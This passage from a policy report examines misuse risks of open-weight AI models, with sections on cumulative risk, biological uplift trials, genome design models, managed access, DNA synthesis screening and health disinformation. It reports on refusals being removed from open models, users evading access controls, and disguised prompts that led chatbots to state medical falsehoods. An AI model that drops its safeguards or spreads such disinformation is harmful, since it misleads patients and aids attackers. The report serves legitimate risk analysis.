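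A short lag can also hide a large gap in ability. On a test of building exploits, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2%, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only two months before GLM-5.2 came out. When closed models have just improved sharply, a lag of a few months may account for most of the difference between a useful assistant and a model capable of formidable attacks.

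### Why the hacking figures do not apply to biology

AISI says that its estimate covers only hacking and does not support conclusions about other abilities. Hacking depends heavily on programming, which almost every developer wants its model to be good at. A computer can also check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, so training models on such attacks takes few resources. Biological experiments take much longer and need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test measures only part of what they require.

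Developers also treat the two subjects differently. A company that removes hazardous biology from its training data may release a model that is far behind the frontier in biology but close to it in programming. The model's lag may then change once someone adapts it. In the gpt-oss study, further training raised several biology scores substantially, partly by ending refusals, but barely changed the hacking scores. Even an accurate measure of the biology lag would compare only the models' test results. To find out whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, researchers have to run trials with people.

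### The drifting baseline

A serious objection to marginal risk is that each release can look harmless beside the last. Return to the voice-cloning developer, whose model raised the number of frauds from 200 a year to 210. Suppose that nine more developers follow. Each compares its model with what is already available and finds that it adds 5%. The increases compound like interest:

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous release | Frauds per year | Increase since the start |
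|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | – |
| 1 | 5% | 210 | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 326 | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 416 | 108% |

If each release raises the risk by 5 percent, ten releases raise it to about 1.63 times its original level. Each of the ten developers could still truthfully report a small marginal risk, and some might report none. Several tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error a few percentage points wide, which could easily hide a real increase of this size.

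Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves, warning that a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any single clear jump. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Yet under their framework, the amount of testing depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed ones, and models well below that level need lighter checks. Moonshot AI's aim of not advancing the overall frontier of hacking has the same weakness. A company could always stay four months behind the best closed models and still make each of their abilities publicly available four months later.

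The steady 5% increase is only an illustration. If each release added 5% of the original risk instead of the latest total, ten releases would raise it by 50%. Many releases would add nothing, because a new model changes what criminals can do only if it suits their purpose better than the models they already have. Banks and families might also improve their defences. But risk could rise faster than in the table if a small gain in ability removed the last obstacle to a serious crime.

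One solution is a fixed baseline. Every developer would compare its model with the tools available on a chosen date, so the tenth developer would have to report an increase of 63%. But this comparison gets harder over time, because evaluators would need to know what people could do with older tools that hardly anyone still uses, when search engines and office software have AI built in.

Another method is to estimate the total risk and set a ceiling on it. With a ceiling of 300 frauds a year, the first eight releases would pass, bringing the total to about 295, and the ninth would fail because it would raise the total to 310. The ninth developer could fairly complain that its model adds no larger a percentage than the others did. Blocking it would prevent about 15 frauds a year but leave the eight earlier models in circulation. Someone also has to justify setting the ceiling at 300 rather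 than 310. For rare disasters such as a deliberate epidemic, there are too few past cases to estimate the total reliably, so developers use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's "High."

Marginal risk remains the right measure of how much difference one developer would make by withholding one model, but it is a poor guide to whether a society is ready for what open models can already do. A government that tracked the total risk could strengthen bank checks or laboratory security as that risk rose, even if no single release appeared to cause the increase.

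## Could an open language model help someone make a biological weapon?

Making a biological weapon has always taken rare expertise. Language models now offer a good deal of expertise to anyone who asks, and an open-weight model offers it even to people whom a company would have turned away. The argument that this is dangerous needs four premises:

1. The model has knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.
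2. A person without training can act on what the model tells them.
3. The lack of this knowledge was what had stopped them.
4. Publishing the weights removes a barrier that a closed service would have kept.

All four conditions have to hold for the same person and the same model. A trained virologist can act on a model's advice but may learn little from it, and a complete beginner who would learn a lot may be unable to use it. There is strong evidence that models contain relevant knowledge, but much weaker evidence that beginners can use it in a laboratory. It is harder still to establish that missing knowledge was what held anyone back.

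### What the models know

Ordinary biology exams mostly measure recall, which a search engine can replace. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure knowledge that is harder to look up. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss troubleshooting, a large part of successful laboratory work. The test's 322 questions on practical virology leave out openly hazardous material but concentrate on methods that could serve either medical research or misuse.

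Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the answer has to pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A random guess is right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, so a score that would be poor in an ordinary exam can be good here. Virologists with internet access average 22.1%, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026).

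By 2025 the leading model had outperformed 94% of the virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off. It scored 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken the test. It also beat all the experts on similar tests of molecular biology and of work with dangerous human pathogens. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, so the comparison probably understates what a good laboratory team knows.

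Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. OpenAI's adapted version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests in 2025. An assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, though it had refused some of CAISI's sensitive biology questions.

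The size of the lag in biology is less certain. Epoch AI's four-month estimate is for general ability, and *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that it relies on a generous definition of catching up. But given how well models performed in 2025, the best open models very probably outscore most virologists by now.

Refusals complicate these comparisons. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several biology tests. Some new models score lower on it than older ones from the same company because they refuse more questions, which doesn't mean they are less capable. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its score on the questions it answers is the better guide to the risk.

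In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe SecureBio's own work as shifting from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Answering the second question requires experiments with people.

### Beginners at a screen

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of difficult, computer-based biology tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks and used either several leading models or ordinary internet sources alone.

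On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with no training in the subject scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts in this study averaged 22.2%, less than the novices who used models. Across all the tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", somewhat overstates this gain because it is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one.

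This is a big effect, but only ten people took the written tests. They had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and switched between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 people, who could program, did the computing tasks. Most of those taking the written tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model to help.

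The models made no clear difference in one set of tasks, where everyone received the main published paper on the problem. People without models scored 58.2%, and people with them scored 53.4%. An error in the instructions makes this result less reliable, but it suggests that models help partly by finding and explaining the right source, so people who already have that source gain less.

The models alone often did better than the novices who were using them. The novices seem to have missed some of the help the models could have given because they asked the wrong questions or distrusted good answers.

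### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

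Participants worked on their own for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. They attempted five tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

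Other measures were more favourable to the models. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. On one task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. Pooling the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

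The trial was too small to narrow this down. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish, but far fewer did. They calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect in the summer of 2025, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

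Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project, which made the work easier than in real life. It was harder in other respects, because they could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Amazon's trials of written plans

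In July 2026 a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published a much larger study, which tested planning rather than laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. About 140 of them worked on the biological scenarios.

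The researchers divided the participants in each field into three groups. One planned with internet search alone, and another had an unnamed pre-release model from the start. The third planned without the model, then used it to revise the plan on a second day. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model, and each plan received four to six assessments.

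Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The model produced no material uplift in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four fields. It produced material uplift only in the radiological scenarios, which shows that the method could detect an effect.

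The bar for material uplift is high, though. An improvement of 8% of the scale, or one that appeared only when people revised their plans, would not have counted. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology cases. Its instruction could sometimes be good without making the finished plans much better than those of people using a search engine.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess how each would have turned out. Amazon was also assessing its own model.

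Krishna and colleagues, also at Amazon, report a trial of the company's closed Nova 2.0 Lite model with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys Insights ran the trial and concluded that the model stayed below Amazon's risk threshold in biology, but improved the technical side of radiological plans. To cross this demanding threshold, the model would have to enable a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably, with help beyond what public tools offer. Krishna and colleagues give few details of the groups or the grading, so outsiders can't judge how well the trial supports the conclusion.

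The two Amazon reports share several authors, a contractor and a pattern of results. They may describe a single trial, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation of each other. The Nova report adds that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the average virologist's score, but still fell short of the threshold when novices used it to plan.

### Why the results differ

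The test scores rose sharply with a model's help, but the biological plans did not improve materially, and the laboratory results were inconclusive. The results differ partly because experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge the model's reply.

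Hong and colleagues think that novices often could not recognise a wrong answer or work out what to ask next. The models made technical errors, and people who used them more were no more likely to succeed at the task the researchers analysed most closely. Forty percent of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that they were missing out.

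Scoring also matters, because a test gives credit for each correct answer, while the main laboratory result records only whether the person finished. A single mistake in the laboratory can spoil a week of good work. Hong and colleagues found the clearest signs of uplift when they counted intermediate steps.

Written plans can overstate or understate what a person is able to do. A plan may convince an expert but fail at the first attempt. It may also look poor because the person wrote little down, even though they could have solved problems as they arose with a model's help. The Amazon study covers what people wrote over a limited period, which may differ a good deal from what they could eventually do.

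### Is knowledge what stops people?

Sceptics can accept all the test scores and still doubt that lack of information was the main obstacle. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and some DNA suppliers check who is ordering and what the sequence encodes. Above all, the attacker must want to cause an epidemic. Publishing a model does not create that wish, and most people angry enough to hurt others have simpler ways to do it.

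The sceptics also have a point about the early research. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists worrying information. No comparison group tried the same task with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show that the chatbots added anything. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND included an internet-only group and found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. But it used only 15 small teams and models from the summer of 2023, so it has little bearing on the models of 2026.

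Hong and colleagues' control group is more informative, and it gives some support to each side. Five beginners completed the core tasks without any AI, which shows that the internet already held enough information for some people. Their success also shows that hands-on skill is not an absolute barrier. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. If beginners can pick up such skills in two months, sceptics have to rely more on arguments about materials and intent.

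SecureBio accepts that real harm requires physical work, but argues that the models keep getting better at several parts of the work, each of which used to take years of training to learn. It expects their help to grow gradually, with no single moment at which a model becomes dangerous, so governments could easily react too late. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and people have had another year's practice in using them.

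Better plans can also matter before laboratory results change. In a made-up case, an attempt needs both a sound plan, which one group in five can write, and successful laboratory work, which one group in 100 can do. If the two are independent, 0.2% of attempts succeed. A model that helps three groups in five write a sound plan raises this to 0.6%. Almost every attempt still fails, and a laboratory trial would find no difference. But if something later raised laboratory success to five in 100, 3% of attempts would succeed, compared with 1% with the old plans.

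The strongest reason for concern is the possible size of the harm. Suppose, again for illustration, that each year there is one chance in 1,000 of a deliberate epidemic that kills a million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If models made such an attack 1.4 times as likely, the average would rise by 400 deaths a year. Nearly every year would still pass without such an attack, so waiting for clear evidence of harm would be a poor policy.

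This reasoning is sound, but the answer depends on the starting probability, which nobody knows. If that probability were one in a million, the same increase would amount to less than one death every two years. Nobody can simply apply the 1.4 from Hong and colleagues' trial to a complete attack either, because the trial measured single tasks in a well-stocked laboratory. The possible scale of the harm is a good reason to fund larger trials and to take modest signs of uplift seriously, but it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a particular model should stay closed.

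The trials also tested only novices. Trained biologists could probably make better use of a model's advice, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. SecureBio's specialists spent about 22 hours questioning the pre-release GPT-5.5. They judged that keeping risky answers general probably made it less useful to novices, but that it might still help experienced people choose a direction. Zhang, in work on profiling attackers, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state programme has the laboratory and staff that a lone beginner lacks, but it also has less need for a chatbot or for the model's weights to be public.

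### What open weights change

Publishing a model's weights makes little difference to misuse unless closed services guard the same knowledge well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. If that is typical, a novice gained little by seeking out an open model in 2025. But closed models vary greatly in how strict they are. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 open and closed models and found that their refusal rates for dangerous biology requests differed by more than 90 percentage points.

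The provider of a closed model can also tighten its safeguards after a bad test result. When the Amazon study found uplift in the radiological scenarios, the company changed the model's training and updated its content filters, and a repeat test no longer crossed the threshold. For Nova 2.0 Lite, it also increased monitoring. If the weights were open, someone running a private copy could avoid all of these measures.

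Monitoring may be more useful in biology than in many other fields because the work takes a long time. People with models in Hong and colleagues' trial sent an average of 23 messages a day, or roughly 900 over the whole period. Any one of those messages might look like a student's question. A company that could see all 900 would have a fair chance of noticing what the person was trying to do, but nobody else would see them if the person ran a downloaded model.

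Nearly all the evidence from human trials comes from closed models, but some of it also applies to open ones. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues used models with the companies' safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) switched off, so their situation was close to that of someone using a downloaded copy. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are also more capable overall than the closed models in that trial, so the participants' use of products from the leading companies is no reason for reassurance.

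Other differences could make an open model more or less useful than the trials suggest. Its user can train it further on biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and none of the human trials tested a model adapted in this way. But data filtering may have left it weak in biology, and NTI expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary systems. A beginner who needs a chatbot's help with basic laboratory work may also struggle to set up a very large model.

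A trial of open-weight models would therefore need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with a closed service and its normal safeguards, and one with an open model that a skilled team had adapted beforehand. The difference in success rate between the last two groups would measure the effect of publishing the weights. Because so few people finished the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, detecting even a doubling of the success rate would require several hundred people in each group.

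## What changes when the open model designs proteins and genomes?

A chatbot can explain an experiment to a beginner, whereas a biological design model proposes the molecule itself, usually for a specialist who already knows what they want to make. Uplift trials with novices are therefore of little use for assessing design models. The main danger of these models is that they might let experts do things no expert could do before.

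### How a design model works

A genome is a long sequence made up of four chemical letters, and a protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. Design models process these sequences much as a language model processes text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model that learned by repeatedly predicting the next letter of DNA and can process up to a million letters at once.

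Evo 2 assesses a mutation by calculating how probable a sequence is with and without the change. A large drop in probability suggests that evolution has tended to remove such changes, often because they are harmful. The model used this method to predict the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without special training for the task. It can also write new DNA one letter at a time, and has produced sequences that resemble small bacterial genomes and entire yeast chromosomes. Generated genomes still need extensive laboratory testing, according to The Microbiologist.

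Anyone can download Evo 2, but few people can do much with it. Arc Institute, which led the project, acknowledges in *Evo 2*, its review of the model's first year, that the model takes a lot of computing power to run. A user also has to know what to ask for, how to interpret the unexplained string of letters the model produces, and how to test it in a laboratory.

Most design models come from universities and research institutes, where scientists expect to check and build on each other's work. Academic teams seldom have a product to protect or the staff to run a monitored online service for years. Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, which makes it more open than almost any leading language model. Other scientists have since tested it on farm animal genetics, where it might help breeders avoid passing on harmful mutations.

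### Beginners and experts

BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) makes the usual distinction between language models, which may help novices build biological weapons, and biological tools, which extend what is possible. A language model that spreads existing knowledge increases the number of people who could cause harm, while a design model might give a small group of experts new capabilities. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, names new pathogens and ways around existing medical defences as the possible harms.

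Some evidence suggests that these models are becoming more capable. Researchers used Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and BlueDot Impact reports that 16 of the new viruses worked and that several were more infectious than the natural ones they were based on. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat bacterial infections. The experiment is good evidence that a model can design a small working genome, but viruses that infect bacteria are among the simplest and best studied, so it would be rash to assume the same success with other genomes.

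*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI making it easier for less-skilled people and states to develop such weapons.

Trained researchers also turn to language models, so the division between chatbots for novices and design tools for experts is only approximate. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful in order to study them. Anthropic linked significant research of this kind to state actors but did not take the cases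 as a sign of an imminent attack.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

Brixi and colleagues trained the larger, 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. They did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the project's leaders, said of the Evo models in a *New York Times* article by Zimmer (2026).

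The team then checked in two ways whether the exclusion had worked. First, they measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next letter. It is 1 for a model that always predicts the next letter with certainty and 4 for one that guesses blindly among four equally likely letters. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses, so it had learned little about them. Second, the model's scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses were unrelated to how well those proteins work. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, a request for one of these viruses produced only random DNA.

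Later evaluations concluded that such exclusions may not give durable protection, and that scientists know little about how much ability they really remove.

Other developers have taken similar steps. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the online version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, does not make predictions for certain viral proteins, and the makers of the protein model ESM3-open filtered viral sequences out of its training data. The paper also describes a model trained on viruses, whose academic developers judged the danger to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. Their reasoning may well be right, but nobody had set a standard for them to meet. Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher, made the same point to Zimmer when he praised the Evo team for its caution, "because they don't get any guidance from anywhere".

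In a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without even a basic safety assessment, Bettelheim and Owens report.

### RAND's index of biological tools

In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that rates AI-enabled biological tools by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results for 57 of the most advanced tools. The assessors rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be examined case by case, while the other 29 fell in neither group.

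Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open. About one in seven tools in the index was therefore both of high concern and free for anyone to download and alter.

A Red rating does not mean that anyone has misused the tool. Several Red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic virus escape immunity, information that vaccine developers also want before the virus changes. The index covers only the leading tools, so the percentages do not describe biological software in general.

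An index like this goes out of date quickly, so RAND is building an observatory that will assess new tools as they appear. It will publish summaries and give trusted government users the details. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their model's risk before deciding how to release it. The calculator would have helped the makers of Protein Set Transformer, although RAND says it will not certify that a model is safe.

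### Managed access to tools and data

If a few tools cause most of the concern, their developers could share them only with people they have vetted. This is managed access, a form of structured access that gives vetted users more access than the public without publishing the weights. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that some biological tools already have restricted access while many others are open.

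OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, announced access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, for vetted developers and US government partners who work on public health and pandemic preparedness. Under the government part of the scheme, named users carry out agreed work, with rules on data protection and expert review.

In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) propose that a developer that finds a worrying ability in a model should delay its release for a limited period, which they call an embargo window. The developer would publish what triggered the delay, what evidence would end it and who decides. Outside experts would use the time to strengthen defences, for example by validating a diagnostic test. The US government's voluntary scheme for advanced AI models, created in June 2026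 with cybersecurity in mind, allows up to 30 days of early access. Trump and colleagues consider this a poor guide for biology, where an assessment may take weeks or months. Releasing a model's weights openly cannot be undone, so the embargo window is also the last chance to change that decision.

Other proposals would restrict the data used to train models. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers who are especially worried about data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because a model trained on them could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Under tiered control, scientists would need approval to use the small part of the data that carries the most risk. Ordinary sequence data would remain public, so a plant geneticist's work would not change. Tiered control would be most useful for data that scientists have not yet collected, because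 public databases are as hard to recall as published model weights.

Deciding which data belong in which tier is hard. Trump and colleagues argue that large collections of genomes may add to a model's abilities even when none of the organisms is listed as dangerous. If so, a short list of restricted data would leave out some of the genomes that matter, and expanding it to cover them would obstruct a great deal of harmless biology.

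### The cost to vaccine and drug research

Scientists who object to these controls can point to Evo 2. Leaving human viruses out of its training data kept the model from learning anything useful about their proteins. This hinders attackers, but it also means the model cannot help a vaccine researcher work out which mutations matter. Zakaria, who stresses the dangers, also expects design tools to speed up work on drugs and vaccines that once took years of experiments.

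Managed access is meant to solve this by giving the vaccine researcher the full model. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and Trump and colleagues fear that the choice would favour people who already have cloud contracts, government connections or a post at a prestigious institution. Expertise in biology is spread across universities, hospitals and public health laboratories in many countries. A scheme that admits a few American companies and agencies could shut out scientists in the regions where an outbreak is most likely to begin. Trump and colleagues also warn that a developer could use a safety delay to protect its market position. They still favour a delay, provided independent auditors can check what it achieves.

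The objection is strongest against blanket restrictions. Thousands of laboratories use design models for work with no connection to dangerous viruses, and a vetting process that takes months would seriously delay them while adding very little security. The objection is weaker against a narrow rule for a few Red tools or a small set of data, particularly if a qualified scientist in Lagos can get approval as quickly as one in Boston. Managed access can also fail, as Anthropic found when the state-linked users it was most concerned about routinely evaded its access controls.

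### General-purpose models that design proteins

All these proposals assume that regulators can tell a biological design model from an ordinary language model. That became harder on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code.

The laboratory tests measured binding, which means that a protein attaches to a chosen target. Many drugs work this way. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results:

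| What the laboratory tested | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned parts of five antibodies used as drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first row shows the hardest test, because GPT-6.2 had to invent a protein, whereas in the other two it altered proteins that already bound their targets. In the first test, GPT-6.2 designed only the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates for the laboratory, so the 10.9% is not the result of GPT-6.2's work alone.

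RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate when its developers first reported on it. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. On MotifBench, a computer-based test of protein design, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but OpenAI's newest internal model scored higher, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the requirements compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Nobody has yet confirmed that last result in a laboratory.

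For an expert, then, GPT-6.2 adds little to the specialised tools, but it may add more for people who could not have used them, since they can describe what they want in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI agents can already choose and run biological tools for a user, which reduces the expertise needed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI model, tested with the company's biology filters off, excelled at running protein-design work and reproducing published biological AI tools. Restricting a tool may therefore gain less time than it used to, just as withholding GPT-2 limited access only until others rebuilt it.

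General-purpose models and specialised biological tools still differ in performance, but much less in who can use them. If an agent can run a design tool for a beginner, the concerns about wider access and new abilities can no longer be treated separately. No one has demonstrated this yet. A protein that binds its target is far from a working drug, let alone a pathogen, and the beginner would still have to do the laboratory work. GPT-6.2 is also a closed model, so OpenAI can monitor its use. But open-weight models have been following closed ones by several months, and developers should now test what an open-weight model can design, as well as what it can explain, before releasing it. A rule that covered only specialised biological tools would not apply to such a model.

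### Screening DNA orders

A protein or genome design is only data until somebody makes it. Scientists usually order the DNA from a synthesis company, which can compare the order with known sequences of concern and check that the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to want it. This screening works the same way whether the sequence came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It also leaves scientists free to use the best models, which avoids many of the drawbacks of withholding them.

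Trump and colleagues call this a material choke point and consider it a practical place to start. They suggest giving screening specialists early access to new models so that these specialists can update their tools before release. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August with nine strategies for countering the various people who might misuse AI in biology. The report treats the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

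In the United States, a general legal duty to screen gene synthesis orders was still a proposal in 2026. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 29 January. According to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers. The duty would extend to firms that make or distribute DNA synthesis equipment, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill also provides for audits and for tests in which experts try to defeat the screening.

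Gene synthesis screening has support from both parties. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan backs screening, and that a second bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write technical standards for it. NTI endorsed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill as a way to reduce risk in the near term. That bill went to the Senate commerce committee the day it was introduced, and AIP's science policy tracker entry, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists no further action.

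## How could open models be misused in health care?

Health care offers simpler ways to misuse a generative model than biology does, because a false medical claim can do harm as soon as a patient believes it, while a protein design is harmless until someone makes the protein. Criminals appear to be using some of these methods already. Open models could also cause harm without any criminal involvement if a clinic downloads one and relies on its advice before anyone has checked it properly.

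Investigators have documented some kinds of deliberate misuse in practice, researchers have demonstrated others only in studies, and some remain hypothetical.

| Deliberate misuse | Status | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonated doctors | Recorded in the world | Fake videos that advertise supplements |
| Fraudulent insurance claims | Recorded in the world, as criminal charges | Faked recordings of patients giving consent |
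| Health disinformation chatbots | Shown in studies | Models that gave false answers when told to |
| Fabricated scans | Shown in studies; use in fraud or sabotage only proposed | Synthetic X-rays that radiologists took for real |
| Tampered medical models | Shown in studies; supplying one to a hospital only proposed | Corrupted models that passed standard tests |

### Health disinformation

Disinformation is false content that someone creates or spreads to deceive. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could turn ordinary language models into chatbots that mislead patients. They instructed five models to give wrong answers that sounded authoritative, then asked each one ten health questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that vaccines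 cause autism and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

Only one of the five, Meta's Llama 3.2-90B Vision, had open weights. It gave disinformation all 20 times, but so did the closed models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok Beta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also closed, did so eight times. When it announced the results, the University of South Australia (2025) took Claude's partial resistance as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible. The researchers used all five models through hosted services and changed no weights, so the test can't measure how much risk open weights add.

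The same group then tested six consumer chatbots with their normal safety settings in November 2025 (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). They gave each chatbot 90 prompts about six false claims, such as that sunscreen causes cancer. Thirty prompts asked for the disinformation directly, and 60 disguised the request with a character or a story. The table counts the answers that presented the false claim as fact.

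| Service and model | Direct requests (of 30) | Disguised requests (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4, open weights) | 14 | 52 |

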